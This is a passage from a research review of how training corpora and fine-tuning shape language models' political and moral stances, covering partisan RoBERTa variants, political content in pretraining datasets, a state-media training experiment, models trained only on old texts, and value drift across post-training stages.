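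Feng and colleagues split their corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up farther from the centre, which they interpreted as a sign of growing polarization. But the later Reddit corpora were larger, with 2.3 times as many posts on the left and 1.5 times as many on the right, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not move it to the extremes.

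They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions on the same data to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy hardly changed for hate speech, but for misinformation it fell from 88.8 percent for the original RoBERTa to 86.0 percent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The versions also made different mistakes. On hate speech against Black people, the left-leaning news version scored 89.9 and the right-leaning Reddit version 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version did best, with 86.9, and the left-leaning Reddit version worst, with 85.1.

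Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at recognizing hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for men don't fit this pattern well, because right-leaning news produced the best score (86.9) and right-leaning Reddit posts produced the worst (83.7). Even so, the classifiers show that the training text affected the models' behaviour as well as their test answers.

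Differences between the corpora could have contributed to these results. Although the corpora had similar numbers of posts, the right-leaning Reddit corpus had about 47 million tokens, compared with 35 million in the left-leaning one and 33 million in the non-political one. Left-leaning and right-leaning forums also discuss different topics. The results cover only one model per corpus, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have differed. RoBERTa may also have learned from Reddit arguments to fill the gap with "disagree" more often, whatever the statement.

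The experiment also did not measure moral foundations. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, prompts about authority and prompts about loyalty each moved assistants by more than five points on the social axis, so RoBERTa's six-point shift could reflect a change in either foundation, or in several at once.

Other studies have compared models trained on partisan or media text with the communities that write or follow it. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) adapted models to online news, television or radio. The models' answers predicted what the audiences of those media told pollsters about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, most accurately for people who followed the media closely. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to answer as members of five political forums on Reddit. However,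 GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and most of the evidence for the correct survey answers, so a model could do well by learning GPT-4o's idea of each forum.

### The politics of ordinary training data

Most models learn from web text that mixes left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured this mixture for three model families whose training data is public. They drew large random samples of English documents and had two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document left or right, they used that label, and if the two labels were opposite, they used Gemma's.

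| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
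| DPO data | OLMo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The fine-tuning data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but what it had was more one-sided.

The ratios depend on how well the two models label documents. In a set of 2,923 American news articles, the models identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones and 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. They also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only 6 percent of Dolma 3 as political. But nearly all of Dolma 3 is neutral, so even a 2 percent error rate would mean that almost a third of the documents labelled political were neutral.

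As a second check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. Among documents from 94 outlets of known slant, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) were classified as left-leaning, so this adds little support.

In all six datasets above, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, which counts against the guess by Park and colleagues that GPT-3.5's MFQ answers leaned right because internet text does. Part of their evidence was that the 40 most prominent right-leaning media sites were 2.7 times as visible in Google searches as their left-leaning counterparts, but search visibility is a poor measure of how many documents end up in a corpus. GPT-3.5's training data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the guess directly.

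### A correlation over eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues next compared the politics of each dataset with the answers of the model trained on it. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined these with 12 instructions to make 72 prompts per statement. Each model answered every prompt 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Like reverse-keyed items, the reversed versions help cancel out a tendency to agree.

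They averaged the answers into a stance from −1 to 1 on each of eight policy issues. For the training data, GPT-5.4 mini judged which documents supported or opposed each policy. With *S* supporting and *O* opposing documents, the stance of a dataset is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

Applying this to their counts for RefinedWeb gives:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
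| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The last step was to correlate the eight stances of each model with the eight stances of its data:

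| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final assistant | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

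The average correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears that models absorb the politics of their training data, because of how the eight policies are worded. Supporting the first four is left-leaning, and supporting the last four is right-leaning. A dataset and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the last four, which by itself produces a high correlation.

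A hypothetical model that leans left by the same amount on every issue, with a stance of +0.5 on the first four policies and −0.5 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's stances. That is slightly higher than Falcon's correlation, even though this model has learned nothing about which issues RefinedWeb is most one-sided on. Falcon's result therefore shows that the model and its data lean the same way, but not that Falcon leans further on the issues where its data is more one-sided.

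The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as they match RefinedWeb. If a model's own corpus shapes its answers, that corpus should predict them better than other corpora do, but Ceron and colleagues compared each model only with its own corpus.

Pythia's correlation with The Pile is not statistically significant. With only eight data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Ceron and colleagues attribute the low value to Pythia's many invalid answers, a common problem with base models. Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight issues. The interval around its correlation includes both zero and 0.88, so the result doesn't show that The Pile influenced Pythia less than the other datasets influenced their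 models.

The figures for OLMo 3 show that the base model already leaned in the same direction as its data, so post-training cannot be the only source of the lean. Ceron and colleagues infer from the correlation's small rise to 0.96 after SFT that the match between data and answers mostly forms in pretraining. But correlation does not measure the strength of the stances, and it would not have changed if SFT had doubled every one. The SFT data did take significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

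Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that changing the data would change the answers. All six datasets lean the same way on all eight issues, so the study could not test what a model would learn from a right-leaning corpus.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, covered more issues. They asked eight fine-tuned models about 32 US Supreme Court cases and retrieved documents on the same cases from five pretraining corpora, using keywords such as "lethal injection". They then used Llama 3 70B to rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80 documents.

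The models' answers matched the corpora significantly but did not strongly match the opinions of survey respondents. The survey distinguished Democrats from Republicans, and a model with only a general leftward lean should have answered much as Democrats did. A shared lean is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the comparison over eight issues. However, only the two OLMo models had trained on the exact corpus that Xu and colleagues analysed. They also found no significant relation between the models' answers and post-training data, in contrast to the correlation of 0.96 for OLMo 3.

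### State media in the training data

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on recent text is a study of Chinese news, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages used for training, for long overlaps with articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions.

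They then gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, further pretraining on one of three Chinese corpora:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- web pages of similar length from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated material

Every version of Llama 2 then received the same fine-tuning on English instructions so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of a Llama 2 that had only the instruction training, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. It picked the answer from the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80 percent of the time.

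Ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so, and a simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the effect of the scripted articles. Comparing scripted with unscripted news is more informative because their topics and dates were similar. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called the country a democracy. The model trained on unscripted news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the model trained on web pages answered that China is autocratic.

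Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1 and with Chinese instructions. But their confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts, not for chance differences between training runs. Their main measure also counts how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a tiny shift in every answer would produce the maximum score. Waight and colleagues note that their models saw the state media last, just before the instruction training, and that text seen late in training tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

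The effect was strongest for prompts in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. A moral questionnaire in English might therefore miss much of what a model learned from a corpus in another language.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, nine research assistants judged the Chinese version more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, those with less press freedom tended to have governments that four models described more favourably in the country's own language. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of state control from other differences between languages, so Waight and colleagues needed the training experiment.

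*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduced a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, which researchers can use for similar experiments elsewhere. It also found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

### No moral questionnaire yet

No published study appears to have given the MFQ or MFQ-2 to models trained on opposed corpora. In the closest studies, Münker and *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* varied the prompt, while *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each, but did not vary any model's training data.

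Training text can change a model's political answers, so it probably also changes its moral scores, but we can't infer from the political results which foundations would change or by how much. Training on state media mostly changed a model's answers about one government. Those answers could become more favourable to the Chinese Communist Party without the model's answers showing any stronger agreement that children should respect authority.

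### An experiment that would isolate the corpus

A researcher could start with one base model and train copies of it on left-leaning text, right-leaning text and neutral text. All the copies would need the same number of tokens and the same training settings, followed by the same short, non-political training in how to answer questions. Here are invented loyalty scores from such an experiment, on the MFQ's scale from 0 to 5:

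| Version of the model | Loyalty |
|---|---|
| Answer training only | 2.6 |
| Neutral corpus | 2.9 |
| Left-leaning corpus | 2.8 |
| Right-leaning corpus | 3.3 |

Loyalty rose by 0.7 after training on conservative text, but 0.3 of that came from further training as such, because the neutral corpus also raised it by 0.3. A researcher with only the first and last rows would attribute the whole rise to conservative text. Loyalty averages 3.05 across the two political corpora, so political text adds another 0.15 on average. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions differ by 0.5, which is the effect of the text's political side.

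The neutral corpus matters because, in Kamal and colleagues' experiments, neutral text shifted political scores about as often as political text did. It should also resemble the partisan corpora in genre. Feng and colleagues' non-political Reddit posts are suitable for comparison with the Reddit corpora, but they would be a poor control for newspaper editorials. An equal mixture of the left-leaning and right-leaning corpora would be a useful fourth condition, because it has the same topics and style as both.

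Matching the topics of the two sides is harder. In the study of 136 countries' state media, Russia's English-language outlets covered international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrated on Ukraine. Models trained on the two could differ because the outlets covered different subjects as well as because they took opposing stances on Crimea. Waight and colleagues matched texts by topic, year and length, which is a good solution but removes part of what makes a corpus partisan. Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents focus more on Christianity and gun laws, and left-leaning ones on affordable housing and minority rights. A model might learn to give more weight to sanctity just because its corpus often discusses religion. Running the experiment with and without matching would show how much the choice of topics contributes.

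Each corpus also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per corpus needed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of δ is roughly

*R* = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.5 takes about six runs per corpus, and detecting a gap of 0.3 takes about sixteen. Even a hundred runs on one newspaper from each side would only compare two newspapers, which also differ in house style, readership and region. A claim about conservative text in general requires several conservative sources and several liberal ones, with separate models trained on each source.

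Researchers should also mix the partisan text into ordinary text instead of training on it last, to avoid exaggerating its influence. Even then, the starting model will already have been trained on a great deal of text from both sides, so the experiment would measure how far a corpus moves an existing profile. Measuring the profile a corpus produces by itself requires training a model from scratch. Some researchers have done this with historical text, although old books differ from modern ones in much more than their values.

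## Models trained only on old texts

Left-wing and right-wing newspapers from the same decade share many assumptions about marriage, race and religion. A model trained only on text printed before 1931 and one trained on today's web contrast much more sharply than models trained on the two kinds of newspaper. Developers also train the old-text models from scratch, so no earlier corpus influences them.

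### Talkie, its twin and two other projects

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

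They also trained a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. In the notes that accompany talkie, they offer the twin for controlled comparisons between old and modern models. The twin did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. This is encouraging for comparing their moral values, which requires models that can process the questions about equally well.

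As Levine and colleagues point out, nearly all modern models learn from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. A pattern that appears in every modern model, such as a higher score for individualizing values than for binding ones, might therefore come from the web rather than from human writing in general. Talkie is one of the few models that researchers could use to distinguish between these explanations.

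A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports that the team trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff years from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models from one family across cutoffs avoids many of the differences between developers.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus has 54 billion tokens, and training went through it about 2.6 times.

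A cutoff sets only the latest date of the text, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) notes about talkie. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from between 1800 and 1900, so the model's moral profile would not describe the values of 1913. For the same reason, comparing models with successive cutoffs can be less sensitive to changes in values than it looks. Suppose 10 percent of the corpus for a model with a 1946 cutoff dates from after 1913, and the writers of that part would score one point lower on authority than earlier writers. The corpus average would fall by only 0.1.

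### Text from after the cutoff

Old corpora usually contain some newer text. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a reprint may include a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

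Kocur's audit of a Polish corpus from 1800 to 1918 shows how hard it is to filter out later text. He searched for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", but first had to drop from his list modern-looking words that were already in use by 1918. Searching for later dates also produced false alarms, because scanning software had turned an encyclopedia's "1289" into "1989". The archive's date field flagged none of 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions. Kocur estimates that, after filtering, later text from one of the two sources makes up at most 0.38 percent of the corpus.

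In talkie's corpus, 0.38 percent would be almost a billion tokens, while the left-leaning Reddit corpus that moved RoBERTa's social score by six points had about 35 million. But that corpus came last in training, and leaked text scattered through pretraining probably has much less influence per token.

Developers check for leakage by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of historical events:

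surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise, meaning how improbable the model rates a text, on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Surprise was higher for events after the model's training cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues tested models trained on old text on 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found a similar rise, while the surprise of a modern Llama model stayed comparatively flat.

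This test detects leaked facts better than leaked morals. A 1975 introduction that condemns a Victorian novelist's views on women could teach a model a later moral judgment without mentioning any event after 1900. Dating documents cautiously helps with both kinds of leak. In a forum thread about Ranke-4B started by iamwil (2025), one of the model's developers wrote that the team drops a document when its source gives an uncertain date, and uses the latest date when several are possible.

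### Fine-tuning without modern dialogues

Developers of a model trained on old text still have to teach it to answer questions. The example dialogues normally used for this would also teach it modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas of how an assistant should behave, including when to refuse and when to present both sides. Carefully filtering modern text out of the pretraining corpus would then achieve little.

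Levine and colleagues instead made prompts and replies from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. Talkie still followed instructions poorly after training on these, so they added DPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's replies. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then did a last round of supervised fine-tuning on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

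Talkie's developers acknowledge that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After the DPO stage, the smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of popular websites. The developers hope to use their own old-text models as judges instead.

A softer view of wives who disobey their husbands would be much harder to notice than a listicle, because nobody knows exactly what talkie's view should have been. The judge rated only how well talkie followed instructions, but preference optimization can strengthen anything that tends to accompany the preferred replies. A moral profile from the conversational version therefore can't be attributed solely to text from before 1931.

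The old books also teach moral values. Etiquette manuals tell readers whom to defer to and what decent people avoid, and most fables end with a moral. Fine-tuning on these books would avoid modern influence but still change the moral profile that pretraining produced. For example, it could raise the model's authority and sanctity scores above the base model's.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out by limiting each reply in their training data to words from the old passage it is based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". For 30 longer dialogues, they used old sources, including catechisms and parliamentary debates from 1853 to 1864.

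But Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, and a language model helped choose which replies to keep. The rule also restricts vocabulary but not opinions, since a passage arguing that servants owe their masters obedience contains most of the words needed to argue the opposite.

The team behind Ranke-4B says it fine-tunes only on text from before each cutoff. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that such models reproduce the normative judgments of their period more reliably, but they give no figures. SourcePulse's *history-llms* describes the project's aim as "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means interfering as little as possible with the normative judgments a model acquired in pretraining. Comparing a model's answers to a moral questionnaire before and after fine-tuning would directly test whether the project achieved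 this aim.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie

No published study appears to have given the MFQ, the MFQ-2 or another values survey to Ranke-4B, TypewriterLM, talkie or talkie's twin. *ChronoCulture* (2026) is similar in subject, but it tests modern models on other people's values. It asks them to estimate how people answered surveys in the past, for example whether the French thought society worried too much about the environment and too little about jobs.

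*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a moral questionnaire. It tests whether talking to a 1930 model changes people's belief that morals have declined. To get moral verdicts from talkie and from a modern model, GPT-5.5, the researchers took eight questions from Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and police permits for guns.

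Yakura and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence. A 1936 question about married women who work became, in paraphrase, "A married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household is ___". Each model completed the sentence with a one-word judgment and then gave a reason. The researchers sampled 25 judgments per sentence from each model and favored the most common position when choosing one reply to represent the model. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 topics.

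This method avoids rating scales, so it is well suited to a model trained on old text, but wording still caused problems. When the sentence was about a woman "ending a pregnancy", talkie completed it as if it meant giving birth, and the researchers had to add "deliberately".

They also set out four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such a model. The conditions were meant for experiments with human participants, but they apply equally well to moral measurement, and the verdicts themselves meet them only in part:

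- **Historical grounding.** Researchers should report which texts the model learned from and check its views against evidence from the period. Talkie's verdicts matched majority opinion on five of the eight Gallup questions. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well 36 percent of the time. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, after the cutoff.
- **Temporal integrity.** The cutoff must hold for the complete system, including fine-tuning and prompts. The paper is inconsistent about this, since it describes talkie as having no instruction tuning in one place and as instruction-tuned in another. If the conversational version answered, Claude had helped to shape it.
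- **Interaction specification.** The choice of prompts and replies must not create the contrast that the study reports. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers forced it to choose one. Its verdicts may be firmer than its usual replies.
- **Comparative attribution.** Researchers should say what the comparison holds constant. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, ability and post-training as well as in its corpus. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using talkie's twin instead.

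The figure of 10 out of 12 also depends on how Yakura and colleagues chose the questions. They ranked items from the General Social Survey by how far public opinion had moved and kept the item with the largest change in each subject. A 1930 model and a modern one are likely to disagree on such items. Yakura and colleagues say that the set samples contested positions, not moral topics in general.

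A single verdict can also hide disagreement in the training text. Talkie's answers split between two sides on euthanasia and on spanking children, as one would expect from a model that imitates many authors. Its representative reply on interracial marriage was that such marriages are "unsuccessful". Strictly, that is a prediction about how they turn out, though it may well express disapproval.

### One questionnaire item, two models

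One authority item in the MFQ's agreement part states, in paraphrase, that men and women have different roles in society. Suppose, as an invented example, that the expected rating is 3.4 for talkie's base model and 2.0 for the web twin. The obvious explanation is that people in 1930 held more traditional views about the sexes and talkie learned these views from their writing, but at least three other things could contribute to the difference.

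The first is the agreement rating scale, which the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. That was after talkie's cutoff, so its corpus should contain almost no examples of the scale, whereas the web has many. Talkie's ratings might therefore reflect little more than how often each digit appeared in old texts such as price lists.

Vocabulary could also affect the model's responses. In 1930 a "role" was often a part in a play, and a model that associates the word with the theatre might respond less strongly to the item than its corpus would justify. In measurement invariance terms, this would lower the item's intercept for talkie.

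Scanning errors are the remaining possibility. Older books often printed "rôle", which scanning software can turn into "r61e". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human-transcribed text. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. If a model has learned less from the same number of tokens, its answers may depend less on a statement's meaning and more on a tendency to answer a certain way.

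The researcher can test each explanation separately. The table continues the invented example:

| Test | Talkie | Web twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original item | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Nonsense statement in the same format | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| "Duties" instead of "roles" | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Original item, with a twin trained on web text containing artificial scanning errors | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

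Talkie rates the nonsense statement 0.4 points higher than the twin does, which suggests that it tends to give higher ratings regardless of content. Replacing "roles" widens the gap by 0.3 points, so the word's old meaning had made talkie's agreement look weaker than it was. Adding scanning errors to the twin's corpus narrows the gap by 0.3 points, so part of the original difference came from poor text quality. If these effects add up, the remaining gap is 1.7 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.0 points.

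They may not add up neatly, because "duties" is a more moral word than "roles", and changing it could change the question's meaning as well as its clarity. Having the models complete a sentence, such as "For a husband to keep house while his wife earns the wages is ___", would provide a check that needs no rating scale. If talkie's completions still express disapproval more often than the twin's, differing values become a much better explanation.

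Even then, each corpus would have only one training run. Repeating a run with 13 billion parameters is expensive, but Kocur trained three Polish models with 47 to 349 million parameters for about $104. At that price a researcher could afford many runs on old and modern text, although models this small might not give usable ratings.

### Whose views survive in print

Even if a gap between talkie and its twin is a real effect of their corpora, it could misrepresent how people's morals have changed. Yakura and colleagues warn that surviving text over-represents literate people with connections to institutions. A participant in the thread started by iamwil quotes the Ranke-4B documentation as saying that published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints".

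TypewriterLM is an extreme case, with about 97.7 percent of its corpus coming from books in Harvard's library collections. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court, are one of the few sources in the corpus that record how people spoke, but they make up only 0.07 percent of it. A moral profile of TypewriterLM would mainly describe the values of authors whose books a university library acquired and kept.

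Which texts reach a model also depends on what happens after publication. *Whose News?* compares the British Newspaper Archive with Victorian press directories to find out which political viewpoints digital collections over-represent or under-represent. The Polish corpus lacks the National Library's newspapers because their text required a login when Kocur collected the data in the summer of 2026. Göttlich and colleagues report an argument by a researcher named Ahmad that models trained on old texts inherit inequalities in which archives survive, which are digitized and which languages dominate.

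An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one tenth of the population would score 2.5 for loyalty and everyone else 3.5, both in 1930 and today. The population average is 3.4 in both periods. If the smaller group wrote 95 percent of the text that survives from 1930, the average over that text is 2.55. If the same group writes half of today's web, the average over the web's text is 3.0. The web twin could then score almost half a point higher for loyalty, although the population's values have not changed.

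The difference in genre between old and modern corpora affects claims about people in 1930, but not claims about the corpora themselves, since the text really does differ. Matching genres, such as by training one model on newspapers from the 1920s and another on newspapers from the 2020s, would remove some of the distortion. But editors chose nearly everything in both, and arguments like those people now have on Reddit mostly went unrecorded a century ago.

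## How fine-tuning changes the values a model expresses

Developers of models trained on old text worry that post-training will give the models modern values. The seventh premise raises the same worry about ordinary models, because if fine-tuning sets the values an assistant expresses, the assistant's moral profile is poor evidence about its pretraining corpus. Two studies compare models' answers across successive stages of post-training, though neither uses a moral questionnaire. One codes free-text replies on political and social issues, and the other uses multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys.

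### Two datasets for supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) selected 550 questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. The questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's 50 questions and called the result the model's value on that topic, for example 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose. In a check of 100 replies, GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' 92 percent of the time.

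They measured change in two ways. Drift size is the share of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that a model needs to come close to the highest or lowest share it ever reaches. ("Close" means within the 95 percent confidence interval.)

Researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains practical tasks with answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of the smaller Llama model's replies that were neutral by 38 percentage points, and this happened within the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15, so the opposing share must have fallen by about 16.

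The 9 percent figure makes the change look faster than it was. It is roughly 500 training steps, or 64,000 examples, more than the entire Alpaca training set. Bhatia and colleagues also saved the WildChat models only every 500 steps, so they could not have detected an earlier change.

The models came to express the stances in their fine-tuning data, even though both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions. Among items on the same topics as the questions, 72 percent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies. They classified 500 of the neutral items and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. A model fine-tuned on WildChat therefore seems to get much of its neutrality from how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, and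 perhaps little from its own pretraining corpus.

The measurements of the base models are less certain. Their prompts contained only a question followed by the word "Response:", and the neutral category includes replies that avoid taking a stance, so off-topic replies probably counted as neutral. Part of the measured drift may therefore come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

### Preference optimization with weak and strong contrasts

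Bhatia and colleagues next applied three kinds of preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, namely PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO works like DPO but does not compare the model with its starting point. It trains the model until the better reply is more probable than the worse one by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length. The researchers used two common training datasets, each with about 61,000 pairs of replies.

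They conclude that this stage changed the models' values very little. The table shows how the neutral share changed after training on UltraFeedback, one of the collections.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Little change" is a fair summary of the table as a whole, but not of every result in it. Most of these nine changes are small compared with WildChat's 0.38, but all are in the same direction. With SimPO, support for climate action rose by 0.27, more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers treat as a real effect of Alpaca.

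They argue that this happens because the preferred and rejected replies in these collections usually differ in length, tone or style, and rarely in values. To test this, they had another model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting replies and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the share of the stance favoured in training changed, averaged over the 11 topics using their results for each topic.

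| Method | WildChat, then support | WildChat, then oppose | Alpaca, then support | Alpaca, then oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The WildChat columns are for the smaller Llama model. The paper prints the same drift sizes for Llama and Qwen after fine-tuning on Alpaca, presumably by mistake. The Alpaca columns therefore count as one result, and it is unclear which model they are for.

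DPO changed the models a great deal when the preference pairs contrasted clearly in values. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only partway toward a stance it rarely took before. That fits the result for immigration, where the share of replies opposing it rose by 0.46, but not the result for abortion, where the share rose by 0.90. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the model must have opposed abortion in at most 10 percent of replies before DPO and at least 90 percent after.

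The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting point. This may not be the full explanation, because the same method moved a model fine-tuned on Alpaca by 0.36 on average (last column). A likely reason for the small effect is that PPO can reward only replies the model itself produces. A model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral seldom writes an opposing reply, so training has little to reinforce. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because DPO used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) 20 times that of PPO and SimPO.

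### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They trained the model on half of these questions, each in 25 rewordings, and tested whether this also changed its answers to the other half. They used eleven training mixtures, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer, *p*, ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

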